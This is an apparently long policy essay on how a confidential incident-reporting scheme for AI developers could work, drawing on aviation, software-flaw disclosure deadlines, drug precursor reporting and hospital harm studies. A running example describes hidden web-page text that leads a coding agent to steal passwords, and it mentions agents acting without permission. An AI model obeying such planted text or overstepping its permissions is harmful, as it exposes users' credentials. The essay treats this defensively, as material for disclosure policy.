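Other members of the scheme need more detail. To test their own agents, they need a sample of the hidden text and a description of what the agent in the incident had permission to do. They should have this within days, since their customers may be in danger too. The reporting developer's main risk is that a competitor works out who sent the report and tells customers.

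Regulators need to know whether the harm is continuing and whether several companies are making the same mistake. The law often sets deadlines for reporting to them. According to the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026), the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has imposed deadlines of 24 hours, 72 hours and 14 days for reporting software flaws and incidents since 11 September 2026. A company that reports to a regulator risks an investigation or a fine.

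The public can usually wait weeks or months to learn about an incident, as long as the people in danger already know. The public includes developers outside the scheme, who need to learn from the incident, and researchers, who need data good enough to check the scheme's conclusions. The reporting company may face bad publicity long after it has fixed the flaw.

In 1974 United reached only part of the first audience, because it warned its own crews but not TWA's.

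### The case for secrecy and the case against

Confidentiality can bring in more reports and franker ones. An engineer writing in confidence might admit that her team skipped a test. Lawyers would probably remove that admission from a public statement, although it may be the most useful part for other developers.

Secrecy can also keep a method of attack from people who would use it. How much this matters depends on the flaw. Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for serious flaws in widely used software, has argued that publishing a few unfixed flaws gives attackers little help, because a typical report describes only one step of an attack and the rest takes a lot of work. But anyone could copy the hidden text that steals passwords, and many jailbreaks are just as easy to copy.

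Customers who aren't told about an incident can't protect themselves. Outsiders also can't check the receiving body's analysis. If its analysts wrongly decide that a flaw affects only one company's model, nobody else will be able to correct them.

A scheme may also end up shielding its members. If all six developers have the same embarrassing flaw, all six have a reason to agree that publication would be dangerous, and their customers won't know that anyone decided to keep it confidential.

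### NASA's survey of pilots

In the late 1990s NASA began the National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service (NAOMS) to measure safety trends, which ASRS can't do. Interviewers telephoned a sample of pilots and asked how often they had experienced events such as bird strikes and engine failures. Between April 2001 and December 2004 they interviewed about 24,000 airline pilots and 5,000 private and other non-airline pilots, according to *Statement of Michael D. Griffin* (Griffin, 2007), the NASA head's testimony to Congress. The project cost $11.3 million, but NASA published no analysis of the results.

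The Associated Press spent 14 months trying to get the data, according to AVweb's *NASA Faces Congressional Inquiry Over Pilot Safety Survey*. NASA refused in 2007, writing that releasing the data could affect "the public confidence in, and the commercial welfare of," airlines and other aviation companies. It cited a legal exemption for confidential commercial information that companies volunteer, and said it also had to protect the pilots' confidentiality.

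Staff of the House Committee on Science and Technology found these reasons weak. Their briefing for the committee's hearing on the dispute, *Aviation Safety* (2007), notes that anyone could already read about near misses in the ASRS database. The survey contractor said it had removed personal details within 24 hours of each interview. The committee also asked NASA for any record of the industry objecting to release, and NASA found none. The pilots' union did oppose releasing the raw data, though it wanted someone to analyse them.

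At the hearing on 31 October, Griffin disowned the letter's wording and promised to release the data by the end of the year. On 31 December, NASA posted more than 16,000 pages, which SpaceNews describes as hard to decipher. Brad Miller, who chaired the committee's oversight panel, complained that NASA had removed much of the information an analyst would need.

The data mattered because they seemed to contradict the official figures. AviationPros' *Airline Profits Not Valued More Than Safety, NASA Says* quoted an unnamed source who said that pilots had reported at least twice as many bird strikes, near collisions and runway incursions as other government systems showed. Either those systems were missing many events or the survey was exaggerating them. Griffin suspected the survey because it implied four times as many engine failures as official records, which he trusted.

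Two reviews in 2009 did not settle the matter. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) found many implausibly large answers and recommended that nobody use the public data to calculate rates or trends. But its reviewers had seen only the redacted version. NASA had replaced dates with years, so the reviewers couldn't look for seasonal changes, and had grouped flying hours into ranges, which made the rates less certain.

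*Aviation Safety* (2009), by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, was less critical of the survey's design but found that nobody had fully analysed the results. NASA had set up groups of aviation experts to judge whether the data were valid, but never let them see the raw data.

Griffin may well have been right about the engine failures, but outsiders could not examine the project properly until the interviews had ended, when it was too late to reword a confusing question. Secrecy was only one cause, since the National Research Council found no sign that the project's team had checked early results for problems. GAO pointed out that other agencies have ways to release sensitive data to suitable researchers. An AI scheme could set up such access before it collects its first report.

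### Deadlines for software flaws

In software, the person who finds a flaw can often pressure the vendor (the company or project responsible for the software) to fix it. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the finder tells the vendor privately, allows it time to release a fix, and then publishes the details. If there is a deadline, the finder publishes even if the vendor misses it, so the vendor has a reason to hurry.

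Project Zero's researchers had previously spent over a decade letting vendors choose when flaws were made public. Many fixes took more than six months, and vendors never fixed some flaws. Project Zero then set a 90-day deadline. By July 2025 it had applied the deadline to 2,131 flaws, and by its own count vendors had fixed 95.5% of them in time.

That figure includes some late fixes. From February 2015, vendors could get another 14 days if they promised a fix within that time. Of the 1,927 flaws since then, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 during the extension. Project Zero published the remaining 60 without a fix.

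The figures suggest that vendors respond to deadlines, but Project Zero has no comparison group. The 40% speedup it reports for one vendor over seven years could partly reflect improvements the vendor would have made anyway. Outside Project Zero, a 2010 study by Arora and colleagues found that disclosure led vendors to release patches sooner, according to *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024).

This is difficult to check with public records. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed* (2026) examined 3,756 flaws with evidence of attacks and found no record of when anyone told the vendor, so it couldn't calculate how long any vendor took to respond. A patch also protects only the people who install it. *CVEs With a CVSS Score Greater Than or Equal to 9* (2026), a study of critical flaws, found that faster disclosure doesn't necessarily lead to faster repair, partly because organisations are slow to apply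 patches.

AI is making it harder to keep a flaw secret for 90 days. Google's *Expanding Transparency* says the company's bug reward programme now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023. Some of the increase may come from people using AI to send more reports, but it is also consistent with several people finding the same flaw.

An invented example shows how this affects the choice of deadline. Suppose attackers have a 0.2% chance each day of finding a particular flaw on their own. The chance that they find it within 90 days is 1 − 0.998⁹⁰, or about 16%. If AI raises the daily chance to 1%, the 90-day chance rises to 1 − 0.99⁹⁰, or about 60%. Keeping it at 16% would require a deadline of about 18 days.

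In November 2026, Project Zero and Anthropic both announced shorter deadlines for flaws they report to others. Silvanovich (2026) explains Project Zero's changes in *Policy and Disclosure*, and *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (Anthropic, 2026) sets out Anthropic's.

| Who reports the flaw, and what kind | Deadline in November 2026 | Announced change |
|---|---|---|
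| Project Zero, most flaws | 90 days | 60 days from 2 February 2027, then 30 days from 3 January 2028 |
| Anthropic, high or critical severity | 90 days | 30 days from 1 January 2027 |
| Anthropic, less severe | 90 days | 45 days from 1 January 2027 |
| Anthropic, already under attack | 7 days | None |

Project Zero used to wait another 30 days after a timely fix to give users time to install it. It has dropped this delay because attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. Anthropic will still wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. The two also disagree about severity. Silvanovich argues that it doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find a flaw, while Anthropic allows more time for less serious flaws.

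Shorter deadlines could backfire. Vendors told Project Zero that they might fix the flaws it reported before worse ones that had no deadline, and that some companies might stop trying if they couldn't keep up. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins warns in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* that maintainers will "burn out and give up". Deadlines also need someone to enforce them. Some of Anthropic's reports of serious flaws were still unpublished after its own 90-day limit, and it gave the maintainers another 30 days.

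AI developers can't simply copy this arrangement. Project Zero finds flaws in other people's software, so it can publish without the vendor's consent. In a voluntary scheme, companies often report their own flaws, and a threat to publish those reports would give them a good reason not to submit any. A deadline would work better for flaws that one developer finds in another's model. Even then, the other developer may only be able to make a jailbreak work less often, rather than remove it completely.

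### Who decides what stays secret?

A scheme could instead keep the report secret and set a deadline for sharing the lesson from it. Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former UN official, proposes something close to this in CircleID's *Safe for Whom*. He once reported himself to ASRS after flying into the corner of controlled airspace. Another radio call had blocked part of the controller's message, and he thought he was cleared to enter when the controller had told him to stay out.

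Accascina was responding to SAFE, a Linux Foundation proposal for AI companies to share findings. SAFE would allow some publication, subject to safety considerations, and he worries that companies will treat damage to their reputation as a safety problem. He would keep reports confidential and make lessons public, with exceptions that are "narrow, documented, reviewable and time-limited".

In the password example, the developer's name, its logs and the engineer's account would stay confidential. The public would learn that a web page can give an agent instructions, and how to limit the damage. Accascina argues that this would benefit members too. Many people build AI outside any membership scheme, and if they keep repeating a mistake that members already understand, members may eventually suffer from it.

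Each of his conditions on exceptions is useful. A narrow exception might allow a company to withhold a method that attackers could use before customers can protect themselves, but not information that would only harm its sales, so NASA's 2007 letter would have failed the test. With a time limit, the lesson is published unless someone makes a new case for secrecy. Project Zero documents its exceptions by publishing a list of the flaws whose deadlines it has extended. By July 2025 there were 10 out of 2,103, and the longest delay was 216 days, for the processor flaws known as Spectre and Meltdown.

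Accascina would let the company correct errors and point out specific dangers, but not be the only judge, and he doesn't say who else should decide. The other members understand the technology, but they may have the same flaw or want to embarrass a competitor. A regulator would need to see the report, which could discourage future reports. The receiving body's staff have already read the report and can act quickly, but they depend on the members' cooperation and perhaps their fees.

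A reasonable compromise would let the receiving body's staff delay publishing a lesson once, for perhaps 30 days, and require an outside panel to approve any longer delay. The panel could include a security specialist and someone who represents users, but nobody employed by a member. It would usually need to see only the draft lesson and the reasons for delay. If the panel didn't approve the delay, the receiving body would publish the lesson.

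None of this helps if the company never reports the failure. In a comment on Accascina's article, Justin Philip Flores points out that air traffic controllers can see what an aircraft is doing without a report from its pilot. Nobody has a comparable view of what happens inside an AI company.

### Staged disclosure

In staged disclosure, the people in danger are told first, then other members, and then the public. Parts of this already exist in software. In July 2025, Google's Project Zero announced a trial in which, within about a week of reporting a flaw, it tells the public that it has done so and which product is affected, but gives no technical details (Willis, 2025). Google will also automatically publish reports submitted from 1 December 2026 that earn a reward of $10,000 or more, at least 30 days after the flaw is fixed. The people who submit them can stay anonymous and suggest edits.

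For the agent that leaks passwords, the stages might look like this, with suggested delays counted from when the developer confirms the flaw.

| Audience | Content | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| People in danger | What to stop doing and how to limit the damage | Up to 24 hours |
| Other members | How to test for the flaw and defend against it for now, without the sender's name | Up to 3 days |
| Regulators | From the developer, whatever the law requires; from the receiving body, summaries without names | The legal deadline for the developer; every three months for the summaries |
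| The public | A notice that some coding agents have a flaw, without the method | About a week |
| The public | The lesson, including the cause and lasting defences | After a fix, or after 90 days at most unless the panel agrees to a delay |
| Approved researchers | Detailed records with exact dates and figures for exposure, under controlled access | Once a year |

The first stage already conflicts with secrecy. A developer can't warn thousands of customers without some attackers hearing about it, and if the developer advises customers to turn off web browsing, those attackers learn where to look. A vaguer warning would help attackers less, but more customers would ignore it.

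The timing can also identify the developer. If one company warns its customers on Monday and members receive an anonymous alert about the same problem on Wednesday, the members will know who reported it. The receiving body could hold the alert for a month, but other companies' customers would be at risk during that time.

Members may also leak what they receive. Project Zero normally refuses to share its reports early with other affected organisations, because it has seen this lead to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about whom to include. Developers outside the scheme might wait 90 days for details that their competitors received in three days.

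If a summary describes serious ongoing harm, a regulator will want to know which company is responsible. Refusing to answer would make the receiving body look as if it were protecting a member, but naming the company might lead other members to stop reporting.

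## How did the COVID-19 pandemic change reporting rates?

The COVID-19 pandemic shows why people shouldn't take a fall in the number of incident reports as good news. In 2020, trade, flying and routine hospital care all shrank within a few months, while many of the people who normally report incidents were at home or overworked. A receiving body that publishes summaries will probably publish the number of reports too, and people may misread a fall in that number.

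The number of reports is the product of four quantities:

reports = exposure × incidents per unit of exposure × share detected × share of those reported

The reporting rate is the number of reports divided by exposure, which is the amount of activity in which incidents could occur, such as flights or shipments. If exposure falls from 100 units to 40 and reports fall from 50 to 30, the number of reports drops by 40%, but the reporting rate rises by 50%, from 0.5 to 0.75.

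The higher rate could mean several things. In this table, also invented, every "after" row produces the same 30 reports.

| | Exposure | Incidents per unit | Share detected | Share of those reported | Reports | Actual incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 2 | 50% | 50% | 50 | 200 |
| After, if the activity became more dangerous | 40 | 3 | 50% | 50% | 30 | 120 |
| After, if detection improved | 40 | 2 | 75% | 50% | 30 | 80 |
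| After, if people became more willing to report | 40 | 2 | 50% | 75% | 30 | 80 |
| After, if the danger doubled and people became less willing to report | 40 | 4 | 50% | 37.5% | 30 | 160 |

A receiving body that knows only the reports and the exposure can't tell these cases apart. There may have been 80 incidents or 160.

### Seized chemicals in early 2020

According to INCB, national authorities reported 175 incidents involving drug precursors through PICS for the first half of 2017, 232 for the first half of 2018, and 206 for the first half of 2019. They reported 133 for the first half of 2020, about 35% fewer than a year earlier.

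INCB also states that the 2020 figure was about 14% below the average for the previous three years. That must be a mistake, because the average of 175, 232 and 206 is 204, and the 2020 figure of 133 is 35% below it. The regional figures also imply a drop of more than 14%. European countries had supplied about 60% of the incidents and their reports fell by about a quarter, while Asian countries had supplied about 20% and theirs fell by more than half. Those two declines alone would reduce the total by about 25%.

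Legal trade in precursors fell too. Exporting governments sent 17% fewer notices of planned shipments through PEN Online in the first half of 2020 (15,270) than in the first half of 2019 (18,490). INCB attributes this to the pandemic, but its monthly figures suggest that much of the decline started earlier.

| Notices sent through PEN Online | 2019 | 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| January and February | 6,093 | 5,162 | −15% |
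| March to June | 12,397 | 10,108 | −18% |

Most countries had no lockdown in January or February 2020, though China's began in late January and may account for part of the early shortfall. But if notices had stayed 15% below the previous year's level, there would have been about 10,500 from March to June, only about 4% more than there actually were. The clearest sign of the pandemic is in May, when notices were 38% below the previous May. Comparing the two half-years hides this because it attributes every difference between them to COVID-19.

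PEN Online notices are a poor measure of exposure for PICS, so dividing by them does not reliably correct the PICS count for the fall in trade. The resulting rate fell 22%, from 11.1 incidents per 1,000 notices in the first half of 2019 to 8.7 in the first half of 2020. However, the notices cover legal shipments of internationally controlled chemicals, while most PICS reports concern chemicals that are not under international control. Smugglers also don't file notices. The right denominator would be something like the number of illegal shipments, which is unknown.

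### Less trafficking, less policing or less reporting?

The fall in PICS reports could mean that traffickers moved fewer chemicals, that officers searched fewer parcels, or that officers found as much as before but were slower to report it. INCB argues that worldwide figures over a long enough period would tend to show the trend in trafficking. But six months is short, and the pandemic disrupted policing in much of the world at once, so combining figures from many countries would not remove the resulting error.

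INCB supports the view that trafficking really fell by citing studies that found drugs had become scarcer in Asia, where PICS reports fell most. This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on customs officers. But INCB also cites studies that found the supply of precursors was largely uninterrupted, and notes that some reports of shortages concerned ordinary products such as gasoline, which cocaine producers use as a solvent.

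Figures on inspections would help more. If officers searched 1,000 parcels and found five suspicious ones before the pandemic, then searched 600 and found three, fewer searches would explain the fall in seizures. This comparison would still be imperfect, since officers with less time may search only the parcels they most suspect.

Late reports may also have contributed to the apparent decline. INCB published its count for early 2020 within about a year, while authorities had had much longer to report incidents from 2017 and 2018. If some reports from 2020 had not yet arrived, the decline was smaller than it looked.

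Late data reversed the trend in another of INCB's figures. Governments at first reported seizing about 5.7 tons of ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, two medicines that traffickers use to make methamphetamine, in 2019. That total left out most of China's seizures. A year later, INCB stated that China alone had seized 8.6 tons of ephedrine in 2019, and it gave the world total for 2020 as 10.3 tons. The 2020 total is about 80% higher than the first figure for 2019, but more than a quarter lower than the 2019 figure with China's 8.6 tons included.

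### The count stayed low after trade recovered

The yearly figures run from 1 November to 1 November. For the first two years, the table gives PICS incidents for January to June only.

| Year to 1 November | New PICS incidents | PEN Online notices |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 206 (half-year) | About 35,500 |
| 2020 | 133 (half-year) | About 31,200 |
| 2021 | Almost 300 | Over 34,200 |
| 2022 | More than 250 | About 35,000 |
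| 2023 | Nearly 500 | About 32,000 |
| 2024 | Over 500 | About 34,400 |

PICS had received over 3,100 reports by November 2020 and over 4,800 by November 2024, an average of about 425 a year between those dates. The annual number of reports was well below that average for the first two years and well above it for the next two.

Incident reporting stayed low for longer than trade did. In the first half of 2019, authorities were reporting at a pace of about 400 incidents a year. By 2022, the number of PEN Online notices was almost back to its 2019 level, but PICS still received reports at well below its 2019 pace. A shortage of users doesn't explain this, since PICS had almost 560 registered users in November 2020 and, according to INCB, more than 600 a year later. Some of them may have been too busy to use it, but registration figures don't measure that.

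The first published figure for 2022 may also have been too low. INCB initially reported more than 250 incidents, but the following year it described nearly 500 incidents as an increase of about 50%, which implies about 330 in 2022. Late reports may account for the difference.

The large rise in reports in 2023 is also hard to explain. INCB says it upgraded PICS in October 2021 so that users could report suspicious shipments as well as seizures. That widened what counted as a reportable event, so the figures before and after are not strictly comparable. But the upgrade alone can't explain the rise, because the 2022 count was the lowest in the table. Officers may have taken time to start using the new option.

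Targeted searches also add reports. In October 2023, 39 countries joined an operation to look for certain precursors of fentanyl and amphetamine-type drugs. INCB says they had reported 34 incidents through the operation by 1 November. Some of those might have gone unnoticed in an ordinary month. The total for 2024 also includes the 109 reports of tablet machines and presses from US Customs and Border Protection. Without those, the total would be about 400, close to the pace before the pandemic.

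The PICS data can't show how much of the fall in 2020, or of the later rise, came from changes in trafficking, policing or reporting. In its report for 2020, INCB thought that pandemic restrictions might have helped to reduce trafficking. In its next report, it wrote that trafficking in controlled precursors appeared "largely unaffected" by restrictions on movement, because it had seen no permanent shift. Both assessments could be true if trafficking dipped briefly and then recovered, but PICS reports didn't recover until 2023.

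### Passengers, flights and flight recorders

Aviation has much better measures of exposure than drug enforcement, but analysts can still choose the wrong one. US airlines carried about 96% fewer passengers in April 2020 than in April 2019, according to the US Bureau of Transportation Statistics. The number of flights fell by much less because airlines kept flying nearly empty aircraft.

If flights and reports to NASA's ASRS both fell by 70% while passenger numbers fell by 96%, reports per flight would be unchanged, but reports per passenger would be 7.5 times as high (0.30/0.04). That increase would not reflect a change in safety, because empty seats don't make a near miss between two aircraft more likely.

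Even reports per flight can mislead if different kinds of flying shrink by different amounts. Suppose airline crews send 10 reports per 1,000 flights, private pilots send 2, and each group makes 100,000 flights. The overall rate is 6 per 1,000. If airline flights then fall to 40,000 and private flights to 80,000, the overall rate drops to 4.7 per 1,000 even though each group reports at the same rate as before, because private pilots report less and now make a larger share of the flights. ASRS is vulnerable to this because most of its reports come through airlines. Comparing its counts from 2019 to 2022 would require dividing airline reports by airline flights and treating private flying separately.

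Flight recorders can help distinguish a change in danger from a change in willingness to report, because they record an event whether or not the pilot reports it. IATA, the airlines' trade association, collects this data from many airlines. It found that unstable approaches, in which an aircraft nears the runway too fast, too high or otherwise badly set up, more than doubled as a share of flights in spring 2020. Many pilots had flown very little for weeks, which may be part of the reason.

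The number of reports per flight can stay steady even when events become more common and pilots report a smaller share of them. If unstable approaches per flight doubled while pilots' reports about them per flight stayed the same, pilots would be reporting half as large a share as before.

The pause in flying also created a new hazard. In August 2020 EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, warned of a growing number of reports of unreliable speed and altitude readings on aircraft leaving storage. Dirt or insects had got into the tubes that measure air pressure. There were few flights, but those by aircraft just out of storage carried a risk that had been rare a year earlier.

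### Fewer reports from hospitals, and more infections

Hospitals had less routine work in the first months of the pandemic, but many of their patients were very ill. *What Has Been the Impact of Covid-19 on Safety Culture?* (Denning et al., 2020) compared error reports at a large British hospital trust after the start of the pandemic with those from the year before and found a statistically significant decrease.

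They suggest that the volume or nature of the work may have changed, and that staff may have perceived risk differently. Their result isn't enough to tell these explanations apart. It comes from one trust, and in a simple before-and-after comparison an existing trend can look like an effect of the pandemic, as happened with the PEN Online notices.

An interrupted time series is a better design. Researchers collect figures for many months before an event, estimate the trend and any seasonal pattern, and project them forward. They then compare the projection with what happened. If reports had been falling by 1% a month since 2018, the projection would include that fall. But the method can't show why reports departed from the projection. Like PICS, it couldn't separate the effect of overworked nurses from the effect of fewer patients if both occurred at the same time.

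American infection data suggest that care became more dangerous in at least one respect. *The Impact of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) on Healthcare-Associated Infections in 2020* (Weiner-Lastinger et al., 2021) examined bloodstream infections from central lines, the tubes that carry drugs into a large vein. In the last quarter of 2020, the ratio of actual infections to the number expected, given how much hospitals used these lines, was about 47% higher than a year earlier.

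Hospitals find these infections largely through laboratory results and set definitions, so the count depends less on whether a busy nurse fills in a form, though changes in testing could still affect it. The infection data also come from different hospitals in a different country, so they don't show what happened at the British trust. But they are a good reason not to assume that a fall in error reports meant fewer errors.

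### Paper, online and automatic channels

Online systems kept running when offices closed. Most authorities that replied to an INCB survey said the pandemic had only slightly affected how quickly they answered PEN Online notices. Importing governments viewed about 90% of the notices they received in the year to November 2020. Some paper procedures had to change. El Salvador, which had required people to hand in precursor requests at a counter, began accepting them electronically at any hour. Canada temporarily issued its permits electronically instead of mailing them.

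But PICS was also online, and its reports fell by 35%. An officer still had to find something to report and then spend time describing it. Many PEN Online notices are compulsory, so officials had a reason to keep sending them even when they were busy.

Automatic records depend even less on staff, though people can decide to stop collecting them. The US government let hospitals skip some infection reporting in the first half of 2020, which is one reason to prefer the figures from later that year. These cases don't allow a fair comparison between channels, because the people, incidents and rules all differed. They suggest that an online form is enough to keep a channel open during an emergency, but that people still need time to fill it in.

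### What AI developers would need to record

AI developers should expect their report counts to change even more abruptly, because a launch can multiply the use of a model within days and a pause can stop it. Developers also change their monitoring software often, which alters how many incidents they detect.

Suppose a developer's agents carry out one million tasks a month, its monitor catches 40% of incidents, and the developer sends the scheme 30 reports a month. It then launches a new agent, tasks rise to three million a month, and a better monitor catches 80% of incidents. If nothing else changes, reports will rise to 30 × 3 × 2 = 180 a month. An outsider who saw this sixfold rise might think the new agent was much less safe. If only 120 reports arrive, either the new agent is a third less likely than the old one to cause an incident on each task, or staff are reporting a smaller share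 of the incidents they find.

No single measure of exposure would suit every kind of report. These are possible choices.

| Kind of event | Possible measure of exposure | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| An agent acts without permission | Tasks or tool calls, separated by what the agent has access to | Hours of operation, if newer agents do more in an hour |
| A user gets past a model's safeguards | Requests on the dangerous subject | All requests, most of which have nothing to do with it |
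| Testers find a flaw | Hours of testing, or the number of attempts | The number of users, who had no part in finding it |
| An agent misbehaves during training | Training runs in which the model can use tools | The number of models released |

Developers may not want competitors to know how many tasks their agents perform. They could give the figures in confidence to the receiving body, which could publish only combined rates. Publishing each company's task count as a broad range would reveal less than an exact figure but make the rates less certain, as happened when NASA grouped pilots' flying hours in its survey data.

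Unlike customs officers, AI developers can often re-examine past activity, which is a large advantage. If a company has kept a sample of old activity logs, it can run its new monitor on them to see how many incidents the old monitor missed. It can also plant artificial incidents among the real records. If the monitor catches 80 of 200 planted incidents, it detects about 40% of that type, although real incidents may be harder to recognise than planted ones. The company can estimate the share of incidents it reported by comparing its internal list of confirmed incidents with what it sent to the receiving body.

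Each report should give the date of the incident as well as the date of reporting, so that analysts can see when recent figures are still incomplete. Members should also tell the receiving body when they do any of these things:

- launch, pause or restart a system
- turn a monitor on or off, or change what triggers it
- change their definition of an incident
- add or remove staff who review incidents

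Analysts could mark these dates on a chart before trying to explain a rise or fall in reporting. Restarts deserve particular attention because the software around an AI agent may have changed while it was out of use, much as conditions can change while an aircraft is in storage.

Chance also affects the number of reports a small scheme receives. With an average of 50 reports a year, random variation alone would often move the count by about seven in either direction, so a fall from 50 to 43 needs no other explanation. The count would vary more if related incidents arrived in clusters.

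A serious incident may reduce reporting, because the engineers who would normally write up near misses will be busy containing it. The scheme may therefore receive the fewest reports during its members' worst emergencies. The receiving body could accept a two-line notice during an emergency and ask for the details a month later. It should also ask how many other incidents members have yet to write up.

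## Do confidential reporting systems reduce harm?

A reporting scheme can reduce harm only if people report to it, somebody changes something as a result, and the change works. Supporters sometimes treat evidence for one of these conditions as evidence for all three. A million reports a year would show that people are willing to report, but the reports would prevent no harm if the receiving body only filed them.

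Health care has some of the best evidence, because researchers can compare incident reports with patients' medical records, which exist whether or not anyone reports an incident.

### How much harm do hospital reports capture?

*Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), a report by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), examined a random sample of 780 patients who left hospital in October 2008. All were on Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. Nurses and coders checked the patients' records for signs of harm, and physicians then reviewed the suspicious cases. They found 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient. The inspector general asked the hospitals which of these events their incident reporting systems had captured.

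*'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) examined three American hospitals with well-established safety programmes. Reviewers checked patient records using a trigger tool, a list of clues that something may have gone wrong, such as an abnormal laboratory result or a dose of an antidote. When they found a clue, they examined the record more closely.

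*To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported* (Christiaans-Dingelhoff, Smits and colleagues, 2011) compared patient records from 14 Dutch hospitals with staff incident reports, patients' complaints and legal claims.

| Study | Sample | Harm events compared | Found in staff reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHS OIG | 780 patients | 293 | 40 (14%) |
| Classen and colleagues | 795 records | 393 | 4 (1%) |
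| Christiaans-Dingelhoff and colleagues | 5,375 records | 498 | 10 (2%) |

These percentages aren't strictly comparable. For example, the American inspectors counted specialised systems such as infection logs, while the Dutch researchers had to leave out anonymous reports. The inspectors also asked about events two years after they happened, and some hospitals may have lost reports or been reluctant to hand them over. But these errors would have to be very large for any of the true capture rates to be good.

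Staff also did not reliably report the worst events. They had reported two of the 18 events in the inspector general's sample that killed or permanently disabled a patient.

Hospital managers thought that staff probably hadn't recognised most of the unreported events as reportable. Often nobody had made an obvious mistake, or the harm was a known side effect. Another 25% of all events were of a kind that staff usually reported but hadn't this time. Even if staff had reported all of these, they would have reported only 38% of all events.

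In the Dutch study, staff had filed 353 incident reports about patients in the sample, but only 12 concerned harm that the record reviewers had found. Many of the others may have described near misses, which this kind of record review isn't designed to find. We therefore can't infer how many near misses staff report from how little of the harm they report.

Reporting can be much more complete. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the FAA receives reports of 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. It probably helps that bird strikes are easy to recognise and usually nobody's fault. Many AI failures will be harder to recognise, like a drug's side effects, because the people who see them may think the model is behaving normally.

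HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* repeated the exercise with patients from October 2018 and found that hospitals had missed about half of the events. TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported* treats this as an improvement on the earlier 86%. It may be one, but the new study also counted events as captured if hospitals had found them by means other than incident reports. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, hospitals had captured 94 of 266 events, mostly by reviewing records or monitoring patients. The inspectors couldn't tell whether hospitals had captured another 16%.

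Hospitals reported few of the 94 captured events to anyone outside the hospital. Medicare or state rules required them to report 15, and they reported five. They voluntarily shared another seven with outside groups for learning, about 9% of the 79 they were not required to report. The numbers are tiny, but a scheme among AI developers would depend on this kind of sharing outside the organization.

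A receiving body also can't learn about events that its members haven't noticed. HHS OIG's *Few Adverse Events in Hospitals Were Reported to State Adverse Event Reporting Systems* found that hospitals had reported only 1% of harm events to the states. The hospitals' own incident systems had missed most of the events that they should have reported but didn't.

### What happens after a report?

Some reports lead to changes. A report to NASA about a holding pattern led the FAA to say it would correct its charts, and pooled data from airlines helped produce a safety alert about faulty radio signals. England's National Patient Safety Agency warned hospitals in 2008 about hydrogen peroxide in the water supply for dialysis patients.

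These cases show that a report can lead to a response, but people tend to remember the reports that did. The inspector general's samples also include reports that led to no response.

| | Patients from October 2008 | Patients from October 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Captured events with information on follow-up | 40 | 48 |
| Events the hospital investigated | 28 | 17 |
| Events that led to changes | 5 changes of policy | 11 improvements, including staff training and closer monitoring |

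The two columns don't show a trend, because the hospitals captured the events in different ways and the later study counted a wider range of changes.

Not every report needs to change a policy. In the later study, hospitals told inspectors that they had skipped investigations when they believed nobody could have prevented the harm, or when they already knew the cause and had dealt with it. Some of these decisions were presumably right. NASA likewise issues alerts about only a small share of its reports. These figures don't show whether anyone acted on the reports that deserved action.

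The effect on total harm might be small. The 293 harm events led to five policy changes, or about 1.7 per 100 events. Even if each change prevented several similar injuries, the overall rate of harm would hardly change.

### Macrae's criticism

*The problem with incident reporting* (Macrae, 2015) argues that health care copied the wrong part of aviation's system, and that "we collect too much and do too little." Patient safety reformers used to talk about an "orange wire": if a mechanic finds a defective wire in one aircraft, airlines everywhere should quickly check the same wire in theirs. This requires somebody to investigate the wire and get the other airlines to act. Macrae thinks health care built a system for collecting reports without doing enough of this follow-up work.

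He draws an unflattering comparison with British Airways, which in 1989 had 47 four-drawer filing cabinets full of past investigations and would have needed a very large staff to search them for trends.

Macrae argues that a report should prompt an investigation, so it doesn't need to be long or even accurate. Knowing that a patient received another patient's medicine is enough to start one. Asking the nurse for more detail may discourage her from reporting and produce incorrect details. He recommends that an independent safety team run the system, rather than the reporter's manager, and that managers have to account for what they improved.

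He would also have staff report fewer familiar events. Falls make up about a fifth of the 1.7 million incidents he cites from England's national system, and he thinks hospitals could count common falls another way. Staff would concentrate on reporting serious, specific or surprising events, and a catch-all category would cover anything else.

The inspector general's findings support parts of this. Staff often didn't know what to report, and few reports changed a policy. But the hospitals investigated 28 of the 40 reported events in the first study, so a lack of investigation wasn't always the problem. More specific criteria could also discourage staff from reporting events that the criteria leave out. Managers said that 9% of all the harm events in that study went unreported because they weren't on the hospital's mandatory reporting list. Macrae's catch-all category would help with this only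 if staff used it.

His description of aviation fits an airline's own safety team better than it fits ASRS, which investigates very little and can't make anyone act. He also argues by comparison and doesn't test whether hospitals that investigate more reports harm fewer patients.

Williams, Cooper and Carson-Stevens (2015), in *Opportunities for incident reporting*, replied to Macrae that large collections of reports can be useful, though they agreed that simply getting more reports was not the answer. Their group had analysed more than 50,000 written reports from primary care and developed a way to draw lessons from them. In his *Author response* (2015), Macrae accepted that such analysis could reveal the causes of common events and help set priorities, but said that collecting data still distracted many organisations from working together on improvements.

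So the disagreement is mostly about where to spend time and money. It matters less for a scheme that receives 50 reports a year, because it could follow up each one and would have too few for much statistical analysis.

### More danger or more trust?

Ten of the 34 hospital administrators interviewed for the inspector general's 2012 study said they sometimes found their own data hard to interpret. A rise in reports, for example, could mean more harm or better reporting.

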